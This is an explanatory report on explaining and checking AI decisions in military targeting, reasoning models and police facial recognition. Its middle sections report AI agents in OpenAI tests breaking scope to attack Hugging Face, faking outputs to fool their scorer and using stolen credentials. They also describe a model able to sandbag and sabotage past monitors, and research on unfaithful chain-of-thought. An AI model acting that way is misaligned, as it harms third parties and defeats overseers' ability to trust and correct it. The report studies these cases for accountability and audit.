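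| Late February 2026 | The site goes into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and emerges as a recommended first-day target | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
| Before the strike | Nobody from the team that assesses harm to civilians reviews the site | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| 28 February, 9.45 am | American and Israeli air strikes begin | US officials |
| 28 February, 10.45 am | The school is hit | The provincial governor, in an interview |

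The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office said it could not meet current needs, and its replacement is years late. The military can update its target information when it decides to, as it did from 2017 for several thousand sites in North Korea, though the critical ones alone took more than a year.

The New York Times found that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years, which would date it to about 2019. The imagery's age explains less than it seems to, because a sharp enough picture from 2019 would have shown a school. The walls were up by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. So either the pictures were poor, or nobody looked at them to check what the building was now. The building's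 classification was older than the imagery and probably did more harm.

If these accounts are right, the error was in the data Maven received. Recommending the site was the expected result of a record that labelled it a "Revolutionary Guard facility", and a replay would very probably produce the same recommendation. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence. A replay that reproduced the recommendation would support the claim that Maven did not malfunction, but it would not settle whether anybody should have relied on a system that couldn't distinguish an old record from a current one.

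Nobody outside the inquiry can run the next step, but the reports allow a rough attempt at changing one factor at a time.

| Change | Would it have saved the school? |
|---|---|
| The database lists the building as a school | Almost certainly, since planners would have removed it from the list |
| The analyst's tool is linked to the database | Only if somebody had acted on the remark |
| The civilian-harm team reviews the site | Unclear, according to the September report |
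| Reviewers have another week | Unknown, since people with years to notice had missed it too |

The analyst's remark is the detail that hindsight is most likely to distort. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes it in its headline as a note saying that the site was a school. The Los Angeles Times says that the analyst remarked on changes at the site, which is a weaker claim, while the New York Times reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. The wording of the remark would help show how clear a warning it was.

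It would also help to know how many other files had similar remarks. Suppose analysts had noted new construction at 300 of 1,000 targets, and 3 of those 300 sites were no longer military. A target with such a remark would then have had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. That is enough to justify checking all 300 before firing missiles at them, but the remark would not have made this target stand out.

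### Human-kept data or the speed of the machine

The argument about blame began within days. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing told Albergotti that the people who compile target lists were at fault, because they had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. Reuters found such information in a scan of Iranian business listings. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, made a similar argument to Military Times. He thought the missile had almost certainly flown to the coordinates it was given.

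Mistakes attributed to faulty data are older than AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US government said its maps and databases had the embassy in the wrong place, but China did not accept this explanation.

Albergotti goes further and suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make the error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it. Software can do both if somebody sets it to, but we can't infer from that what this system did. According to the September account, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't do so here.

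Critics of AI-assisted targeting point to its pace. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, quoted in Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Financial Times article, compares about 2,000 targets in the first six months of the campaign against Islamic State with the same number in the first four days against Iran. The rate against Iran was roughly 45 times higher. Officials involved in the inquiry said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

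Compiling a target list faster doesn't reduce the time needed to review it. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or five ten-hour days for ten reviewers. An army that can compile the list in minutes has to find those reviewers, accept a shorter list or skip some of the review. The Pentagon cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

These two explanations answer different contrastive questions. Bad data explains why the list contained the school rather than only real military sites. Haste, thin staffing and misplaced reliance on Maven may explain why nobody caught the mistake before launch. The evidence for the first explanation is stronger, because anyone can compare the satellite images with the reported classification. Testing the second requires records that are still secret, such as how long each reviewer had the file open. It is also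 unclear whether commanders started target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, though one former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, is a named source whose views don't clearly support either side. He told Albergotti that people might come to rely too heavily on machine outputs and cut short their own review. He also told the Los Angeles Times, as The Decoder reports, that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

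On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and if so, whether a human had verified it. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar request days before. The Pentagon could evade the House question by truthfully replying that humans identified the site years ago, even if Maven moved it up the list last February. A request for every step at which Maven handled the site, including what each reviewer saw and how long they had, would be harder to evade. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over such decisions.

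The law also required the attackers to do everything feasible to check the target. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that they had not, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That finding doesn't depend on whether a person or a program made the first mistake.

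### What a screen might have shown

Most of the techniques for real-time explanation would have been useless or harmful at Minab. A relevance map of the satellite image would have highlighted walls and roofs whether the image was a week old or seven years old. A bar chart of Shapley values might have shown that the label "Revolutionary Guard facility" accounted for most of the site's high ranking. The chart could have been faithful to the software, but it would also have given the reviewer another reason to approve.

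The age and source of the record would have been more useful. A line on the screen could have given the date when someone last confirmed the building's use and stated that Maven had not searched analysts' remarks in other systems. It might take five seconds to read. Like "Mode 1 not checked" for the Patriot crew, it would have shown the reviewer what information the software lacked.

There was time to read it. The school wasn't going to move, so the deadline came from the war plan. Planners wanted to move quickly to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond, but they could have left doubtful sites until the second day.

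It is uncertain whether reviewers would have acted on the warning. If 600 of the 1,000 targets had old records, reviewers would soon stop noticing a warning that appeared on all 600. Software could narrow the list by checking each of those targets against public maps, business listings and school websites. If that left 15 sites with both an old record and signs of civilian use, a reviewer could spend an hour on each.

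Explaining the system better in advance might have mattered as much. The September report could not establish why some staff expected Maven to flag stale data. Anyone who expected this had reason to take a screen without warnings as a sign that the data was current. One sentence in their training saying that Maven does not check whether a target record is still true could have corrected this belief.

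That sentence may now be out of date. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says these functions have already caught some anomalies. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Central Command has also made dozens of adjustments to Maven and added public data on where civilians are. Some defence officials and experts warn privately that the chances of a repeat are still high. Judging how well the new functions work would also require knowing how many anomalies they miss, which testers could estimate by planting known errors in the database.

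### Patterns of harm in Somalia

People without access to internal records can look for a pattern across many strikes. Shabibi (2026) did so in *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. In December 2017, the military introduced Maven's object-recognition software at an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the software's introduction, and finds no evidence that the software reduced harm.

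Outsiders can use local news, hospital reports, interviews and official announcements of strikes to check advocates' claim that AI makes strikes more precise. If the claim is right, harm to civilians should fall relative to the number of strikes, other things being equal. When outsiders look for that fall and can't find it, the military ought to produce its own figures.

It is much harder to show that the software caused the increase. An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters.

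| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 20 | 60 |
| Civilian deaths | 10 | 24 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Deaths more than doubled, but the average strike killed a fifth fewer civilians. Anyone who blames Maven for the increase in deaths should also credit it with the lower rate per strike, though it may have had little to do with either. Conditions in Somalia changed a lot at about the same time, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for American strikes there in March 2017. Comparing Somalia with a similar campaign that didn't have Maven would help, if there were one. Reporting may also have improved, so that researchers counted deaths they would have missed before.

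The number of strikes that Maven aided is classified, which limits the method further. If the software had aided only 6 of the 60 strikes and had halved the harm in those, total deaths would have fallen by about 5 per cent. Outsiders could not distinguish a change of that size, up or down, from normal year-to-year variation.

An individual case can show more if someone reveals what happened inside the operation. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, helicopters fired on a vehicle carrying three men. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told NPR, the American public radio network, that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, when a book by the journalist Katrina Manson revealed that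 the software had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. The ground commander then called in the attack. The detection was correct, but to find out why the commander took the vehicle for a threat, an investigator would need to know what label, if any, appeared beside it on the screen.

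## When the system explains itself in words

Unlike a relevance map, a language model can answer "why?" in fluent sentences. But it writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word, and that procedure doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true.

### Reasoning, justification and citation

Suppose an army headquarters gives a language model a folder of intelligence reports and a list of 20 buildings, and asks which ones a reconnaissance drone should visit first. The model ranks a warehouse first, mainly because it was the first building on the list it was given. Nobody at headquarters knows this, and a planner wants to know why the model chose the warehouse.

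The model may have written out its reasoning before giving the ranking: "Lorries arrive at night and there is a new guard post, so the warehouse comes first." Researchers call this a chain of thought. Every word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so this reasoning could have helped produce the ranking. It is only weak evidence of the ranking's cause, though, because the model might have put the warehouse first whatever it had written. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), a study of eight models, explains that some return two separate texts, one with the internal reasoning and one for the user. Logs should include both, since the planner normally sees only the second.

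If the planner asks for an explanation once the ranking has appeared, the model writes a justification that can't have caused the ranking. The justification is evidence that somebody could make a case for the warehouse from the reports in the folder. The model may not have given the answer it is defending. In part of the same study, a program inserted an earlier answer into the conversation as though the model had just produced it.

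The model can also cite documents, such as reports 7 and 12. Citations are the easiest of these explanations to check, because the planner can look up the reports and see whether they exist and support the claim without knowing anything about the model. She still won't know whether the reports influenced the ranking, since a model can produce an answer first and then find reports to support it.

### Legal justifications for strikes

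Military Times and other outlets describe Claude as ranking targets inside Maven. Military Times also reports that Claude drafts a legal justification for each strike, but gives no source for this.

A draft like this would be written after the ranking but before the strike, and could be useful to a military lawyer. If it describes a building as a naval headquarters with no civilians living nearby, she has two claims to check. If both are true, the draft shows that the strike can be defended. It does not show why the building moved up the list, which might have been because of a phrase that appeared in several reports. A model working from the record that labelled the school at Minab a Revolutionary Guard facility could have drafted a plausible justification for hitting it.

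The lawyer can see how little the draft reveals about the ranking by asking for a second draft about a site the model ranked 900th. If the second is just as convincing, neither draft explains the order of the list.

Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at US Central Command, told a panel that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, will ultimately be held responsible for a strike. A commander who signs a machine-drafted justification therefore answers for reasons he did not think of and the software may not have acted on.

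### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether written reasoning is faithful by planting a cause and seeing whether the model mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the test, which follows work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025:

1. The researchers collect questions that the model answers correctly.
2. They ask the same questions again, with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
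3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning in those cases and decides whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

Suppose the model gets 700 questions right without a hint, switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them, and acknowledges the hint in 80 of those. Its score is 80 out of 200, or 40 per cent. The other 500 don't count, because there is no sign that the hint changed the model's answers. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

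Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a similar test with exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary model from the same company. That is a large improvement, but a planner reading DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would still have missed the planted cause in about two cases out of five.

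Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a planner might learn when a bad tip misled a model but not when a good tip gave it the right answer.

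Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare because their rules for counting an acknowledgement differ. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) accepts any sign in the reasoning that someone had suggested an answer, including "it seems to be the expected answer". *CRoS* requires an explicit statement in the reasoning that the hint influenced the result. The same transcripts would probably score higher under the looser rule.

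*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test is too harsh, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A tip about the warehouse might make the model look more closely at reports on it, find the night deliveries and rank the warehouse first because of them. Reasoning that described only the deliveries would be incomplete, but not false. Investigators reviewing the ranking would still want to know about the tip.

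The model's own opinion of a document is a more awkward kind of influence. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stick to a source they had been given, and classified their reasoning on what it calls opposing sources. In 65.1 per cent of cases, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. On safety and social topics the figure was 96.7 per cent. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and depart from its content without saying so. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful 81.3 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both date from 2024, so these percentages may not apply to models an army would buy now.

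According to the paper, Claude's pattern is more dangerous for a person monitoring the reasoning. The reasoning looks responsible, and only someone who has the original instruction can see that the model has replaced its task with a different one. For an investigator who has the instruction, though, Claude's reasoning is much more useful than GPT-4o's, because it shows why the output departed from the source.

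### What the agents wrote before they attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. The agents had been assigned ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software through a specified flaw. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

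OpenAI invited in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out to establish what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used.

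The first transcripts the investigators received were a poor sample. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they covered only about 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI later supplied a much broader set. To check how complete it was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and an author or likely author for six more. Allowing for gaps within transcripts, they estimated they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Any investigator with two sets of records can use this method.

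The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

At least 96 transcripts also contained outputs that agents had faked to fool the software that would score their work. All the fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out more convincing ones.

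To study motive, the investigators had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 had shown interest in the scoring software, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 in gaining shared equipment or passwords, and 21 in helping other agents. Most agents had several motives. When the model had to choose a main one for each agent, it chose interest in the scoring software for about 60 per cent and interest in solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent.

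This reasoning is worth taking seriously because the agents wrote it before they acted, and it matches their messages to one another. It also contains admissions that an agent writing a cover story would have left out. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search for agents trying to manipulate their own written reasoning to fool the scorer found none.

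The agents also mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not included such a check. A false belief can still explain an action, and one way to test this explanation would be to tell the agents that nobody will check their transcripts and see whether they still attack. The investigators couldn't try this on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so the finding about motive rests on what the agents wrote and did.

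Wijk and colleagues report other doubts. They had no time to check the classification of motives carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private software under a harmless description, Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. An early search for deception also missed the faked outputs. The investigators found little reasoning about hiding from people, but these problems make that result less reassuring.

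The work took six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. People could not have read everything in that time, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. At 240 words a minute, one person would need 208 hours to read four million tokens, or roughly three million words.

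OpenAI also set the scope and could redact private information. It let the investigators quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by the report's findings. How the agents' motives arose in training was outside the scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to cover that too.

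### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

Wijk and colleagues could say something about the agents' motives because the agents wrote down so much that incriminated them. Later models may write down less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September for the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how readily someone reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in the model's technical documentation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

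OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks without being detected by OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

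These results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. A model that misbehaves less could be safer overall even if its misbehaviour is harder to detect, but that is little help to an investigator, who starts work only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

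The design of future models may make this more urgent. Fortune (2026) covers reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times before producing a word. More of the model's reasoning can then happen in numbers that nobody can read. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

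### Checking a stated reason

The planner with the warehouse can check the model's explanation in several ways. The times below are rough and assume the model takes 20 seconds to answer.

| Check | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reasoning | 1,500 words | 6 minutes |
| Change the facts and ask again | 30 runs | 10 minutes, or 20 seconds if they all run at once |
| Follow the citations | 12 citations at 3 minutes each | 36 minutes |
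| Examine the model's internals | One classifier, trained in advance | Under a second, after days or weeks of preparation |

An operator who has time to read only 24 words before acting can't do the first three herself, so engineers would have to do them beforehand.

Changing the facts given to the model is the most informative check for the effort it takes. The model's stated reason for choosing the warehouse was the night deliveries, so the planner deletes them from the reports and runs the model again. Because the model's answers vary by chance, she runs each version of the reports ten times.

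| Version | Warehouse ranked first |
|---|---|
| Original folder and list | 9 times out of 10 |
| Night deliveries removed | 9 times out of 10 |
| Warehouse moved to the bottom of the list | 2 times out of 10 |

The order of the list made a large difference and the stated reason made no visible difference, so she would have missed the real cause if she had tested only the reason the model gave. Order is worth testing routinely, because Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that rearranging multiple-choice options could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises that work.

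Researchers also measure whether an explanation helps somebody to predict what the model will do in a changed case. In the method that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out, a predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the new answer. It then predicts again with the explanation in front of it. The value of the explanation is the improvement:

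gain = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

If a planner correctly predicts 12 of 20 changed cases without the explanation and 15 with it, the gain is 15 percentage points. She has to predict what the model will say, which may differ from the right answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns its predictors about this difference.

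The most recent results are discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked two models to explain their own mistakes and odd behaviour, which is what an investigator usually needs explained. The explanations did not help any of five other models predict what the two would do. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The predictors were all software, so people might do better or worse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs this kind of test with human users as well, and an army could run it with its own planners.

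To follow a citation, the planner opens the report, finds the passage and checks that it supports the model's statement. She also needs the report's date and original source, because reports 7 and 12 may both be based on the same rumour. The findings on Claude and GPT-4o are a reason to read the passage itself instead of the model's summary. Checking 1,000 targets with 12 citations each would take 600 hours. Checking a random sample of 50 targets would take 30 hours and show roughly how common bad citations are. But a sample could easily miss a bad citation with serious consequences, so the targets where a mistake would do the most harm need a full check.

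Investigators can also alter the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes, rephrasing it and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the warehouse still comes first with filler in place of the reasoning, the model didn't need that reasoning to reach its answer. But such tests compare one output with another, and Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), point out that they may measure consistency rather than how the model works inside.

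Looking inside a network requires access to the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes one approach. The researchers collected reasoning that a model wrote when it solved questions by itself, and reasoning it wrote when they gave it the answer and asked for a convincing argument. They then trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to distinguish the two using the network's internal numbers at the end of each text. When they recorded those numbers, they left the instruction that gave away the answer out of the network's input, so the probe could not simply detect that instruction.

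A probe like this could show the planner that the reasoning about the warehouse resembles an argument written to fit a known answer, but not that the real cause was the order of the list. The probe might also be responding to style, since text written to convince may be worded differently. To guard against that, the researchers built another set of cases in which a tentative hint had moved the model from a wrong answer to the right one, and the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

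Many buyers can't use a probe because they reach the model through a supplier's connection and receive only text. An army that wants this kind of evidence after an incident needs a contract that gives it access to the model's internals and to an archived copy that still runs.

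## Facial recognition and risk scores in policing

Live facial recognition gives a police officer two photographs and a score, without written reasons, and she has only until the man walks out of reach to decide whether to stop him. Other police software leaves far more time. A detective who searches a database with a picture from a security camera can spend days checking the result, and a custody officer reading a suspect's risk score usually has hours.

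### From the camera to the street

Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes how a facial recognition system in Victoria, central London, alerted an officer in a police van to a possible match. Officers nearby approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

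The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, uses a watchlist of about 17,000 people, mostly compiled from custody photographs. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the official guidance for forces, sets out what the software does. It finds each face in the video, turns it into a template (a list of numbers) and compares that template with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system raises an alert if a score passes a threshold. A common way to score two templates, a and b, is:

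similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a template is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If one template were (0.6, 0.8) and the other (0.8, 0.6), both lengths would be 1 and the score would be 0.96. Real templates often have hundreds of numbers, and none of them directly measures a feature such as the width of the nose. The score isn't a probability, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean there is a 64 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same man.

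British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) forbids action on an alert alone. After an alert, an operator or an officer on the street sees the camera image beside the watchlist image, with information about why the person is of interest. They consider how well the system is performing, the conditions and their own experience, then record their decision. If they approach the person, they also consider what that person says and does.

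The officer can tell the man she has stopped that a camera picked him out as a possible match, and perhaps what the person on the watchlist is wanted for. She can't tell him why the software scored his face so highly, because nobody at the scene knows. If the match is wrong, naming the person on the watchlist could reveal that person's police record to a stranger.

According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), a facial recognition system near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist, in February 2024. Their resemblance would have been a short and fairly complete explanation of the match, but the officers asked Thompson to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Someone in his position who wants the record of the alert has to ask quickly, because the College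 of Policing tells forces to delete false alerts within 31 days.

### One alert in three

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, and the software correctly flags 20 wanted people but wrongly flags one face in 10,000. Then 10 of its 30 alerts are false, or one in three.

share of alerts that are wrong = false alerts / (false alerts + correct alerts)

The answer depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past, even though the software performs equally well each time.

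| Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 83% |

When an officer receives a facial recognition alert, the message "One alert in three here is wrong" may help her more than a map of facial features, and it takes about two seconds to read. A map might highlight the eyes and jaw, but it would probably highlight much the same areas for a wanted man and for his brother. The officer can compare the faces herself, but she can't tell from the photographs how often pictures this similar show different people. She needs to know that before deciding whether to question someone or handcuff him.

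The figure doesn't show which 10 of the 30 alerts are false. A force could improve it by grouping alerts by score. If one of the 15 alerts scoring above 0.75 was false, and nine of the 15 lower-scoring alerts were false, the officer would have good reason to treat the two groups differently. It is less certain that she would do so, since confidence labels brought the Australian students no overall benefit.

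### Police figures and laboratory tests

Forces usually report false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which makes the numbers look tiny. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a rate of 0.0003 per cent for the year to September 2025. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* noted in November 2026 that the force had not published a newer annual report. The table compares the Met's figures with those of two other British forces and an Australian force.

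| Force | Faces scanned | False alerts | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | Over 3 million | 10 | About 1% at most |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 100% (1 of 1) |
| Sussex Police | 180,000 | 0 | 0% (0 of 61) |
| Western Australia Police | Over 905,000 | 8 | 3.8% (8 of 209) |

The first percentage is an estimate. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using the technology that year, and if each followed a correct alert, there were at least 962 correct alerts and 10 false ones. The railway figures come from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. British Transport Police had a slightly lower false alert rate per face than the Metropolitan Police, but its only alert was wrong. *London expands LFR despite weak results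 from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, with still only one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

The Sussex figures are in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, and the Australian ones are in Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. Greater Manchester Police claims one misidentification in more than a million scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026). All these figures come from the forces themselves, and none includes the wanted people the cameras missed.

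Four of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts led to no stop, and six led to conversations of under five minutes. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the 10 people were black. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the ethnic mix of the people scanned. If 30 per cent were black and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more out of 10 would happen by chance in about one in 600 samples. If half were black, it would happen in about one in 18. Even unbiased software could produce the imbalance if the watchlist contained a high proportion of black people, because a passer-by is more likely to resemble someone of the same ethnic group. Laboratory tests matter because ten cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

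The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's software in 2023. With a watchlist of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.6, it recognised 89 per cent of the people it should have and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting, but at lower thresholds black people received more false alerts. A force that lowers its threshold to catch more wanted people may therefore also change who gets stopped by mistake.

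### Searching for a face after a crime

Retrospective facial recognition compares a picture from an investigation with stored custody photographs. Under the Metropolitan Police policy, a trained user receives the possible matches in ranked order with their scores and decides whether any is good enough to pass to the investigator. No one is about to leave the area, so the investigator has time to look for other evidence.

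Some investigators don't use that time to check a match. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton. Software had matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he says he has never visited. The police inspectorate for England and Wales found in November 2026 that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers in an accompanying Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026). The 779 people who answered were 13 per cent of those eligible, so the true share could be different.

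The software they use for searches has a worse record than the live systems. In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory published tests of the older Cognitec algorithm on the Police National Database, using searches for people who had no photograph in the test collection. At one setting, it returned a wrong candidate for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people, 5.5 per cent of black people overall and 9.9 per cent of black women. An error rate averaged over everyone would badly mislead a detective looking at a black woman's photograph. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the change after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. The Home Office plans to make a newer algorithm available in 2027.

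### A risk score in the custody suite

Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, used to run a program called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART. It helped custody officers decide whether to offer an arrested person a place on a scheme that let people avoid prosecution if they met certain conditions. HART predicted whether the person would commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate) or none (low). The scheme was for people at moderate risk.

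Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes described HART in a 2018 paper. The system used 34 facts about each person, mostly criminal history but also age, sex and postcode. Each of its 509 decision trees voted for a category, and HART chose the category with the most votes. The trees contained more than four million decision points between them, too many for anyone to read. In a test on custody records from 2013, which were not in its training data, HART chose the right category about 63 per cent of the time.

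In an invented case, 260 trees vote "high" for a man of 24, 180 vote "moderate" and 69 vote "low". The custody officer gets a list of contributing factors:

- first arrest at 14
- latest arrest 40 days ago
- age 24
- postcode

The man can check these facts. If the latest arrest was of somebody else with the same name, the officer can correct the record and run the program again. If 250 trees now vote "moderate" and 190 "high", the mistaken record changed the result, and the man may get his place on the scheme.

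But an accurate list doesn't by itself show that an early arrest causes later offending, that this man will offend, or that using his postcode is fair. Police find more crime where they patrol more, so a postcode can partly measure past policing, and the HART researchers acknowledged that this might create a feedback loop. The list would also leave out the designers' decision to make HART overestimate risk more often than it underestimated it, because they considered missing a serious offender the worse mistake. For someone close to the line between moderate and high, that choice could be the main reason he missed out.

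Scores for places have similar limits. Nine burglaries on a street in a month may justify sending a patrol there, but they are not evidence that a particular man walking down it is a burglar.

### What courts have required

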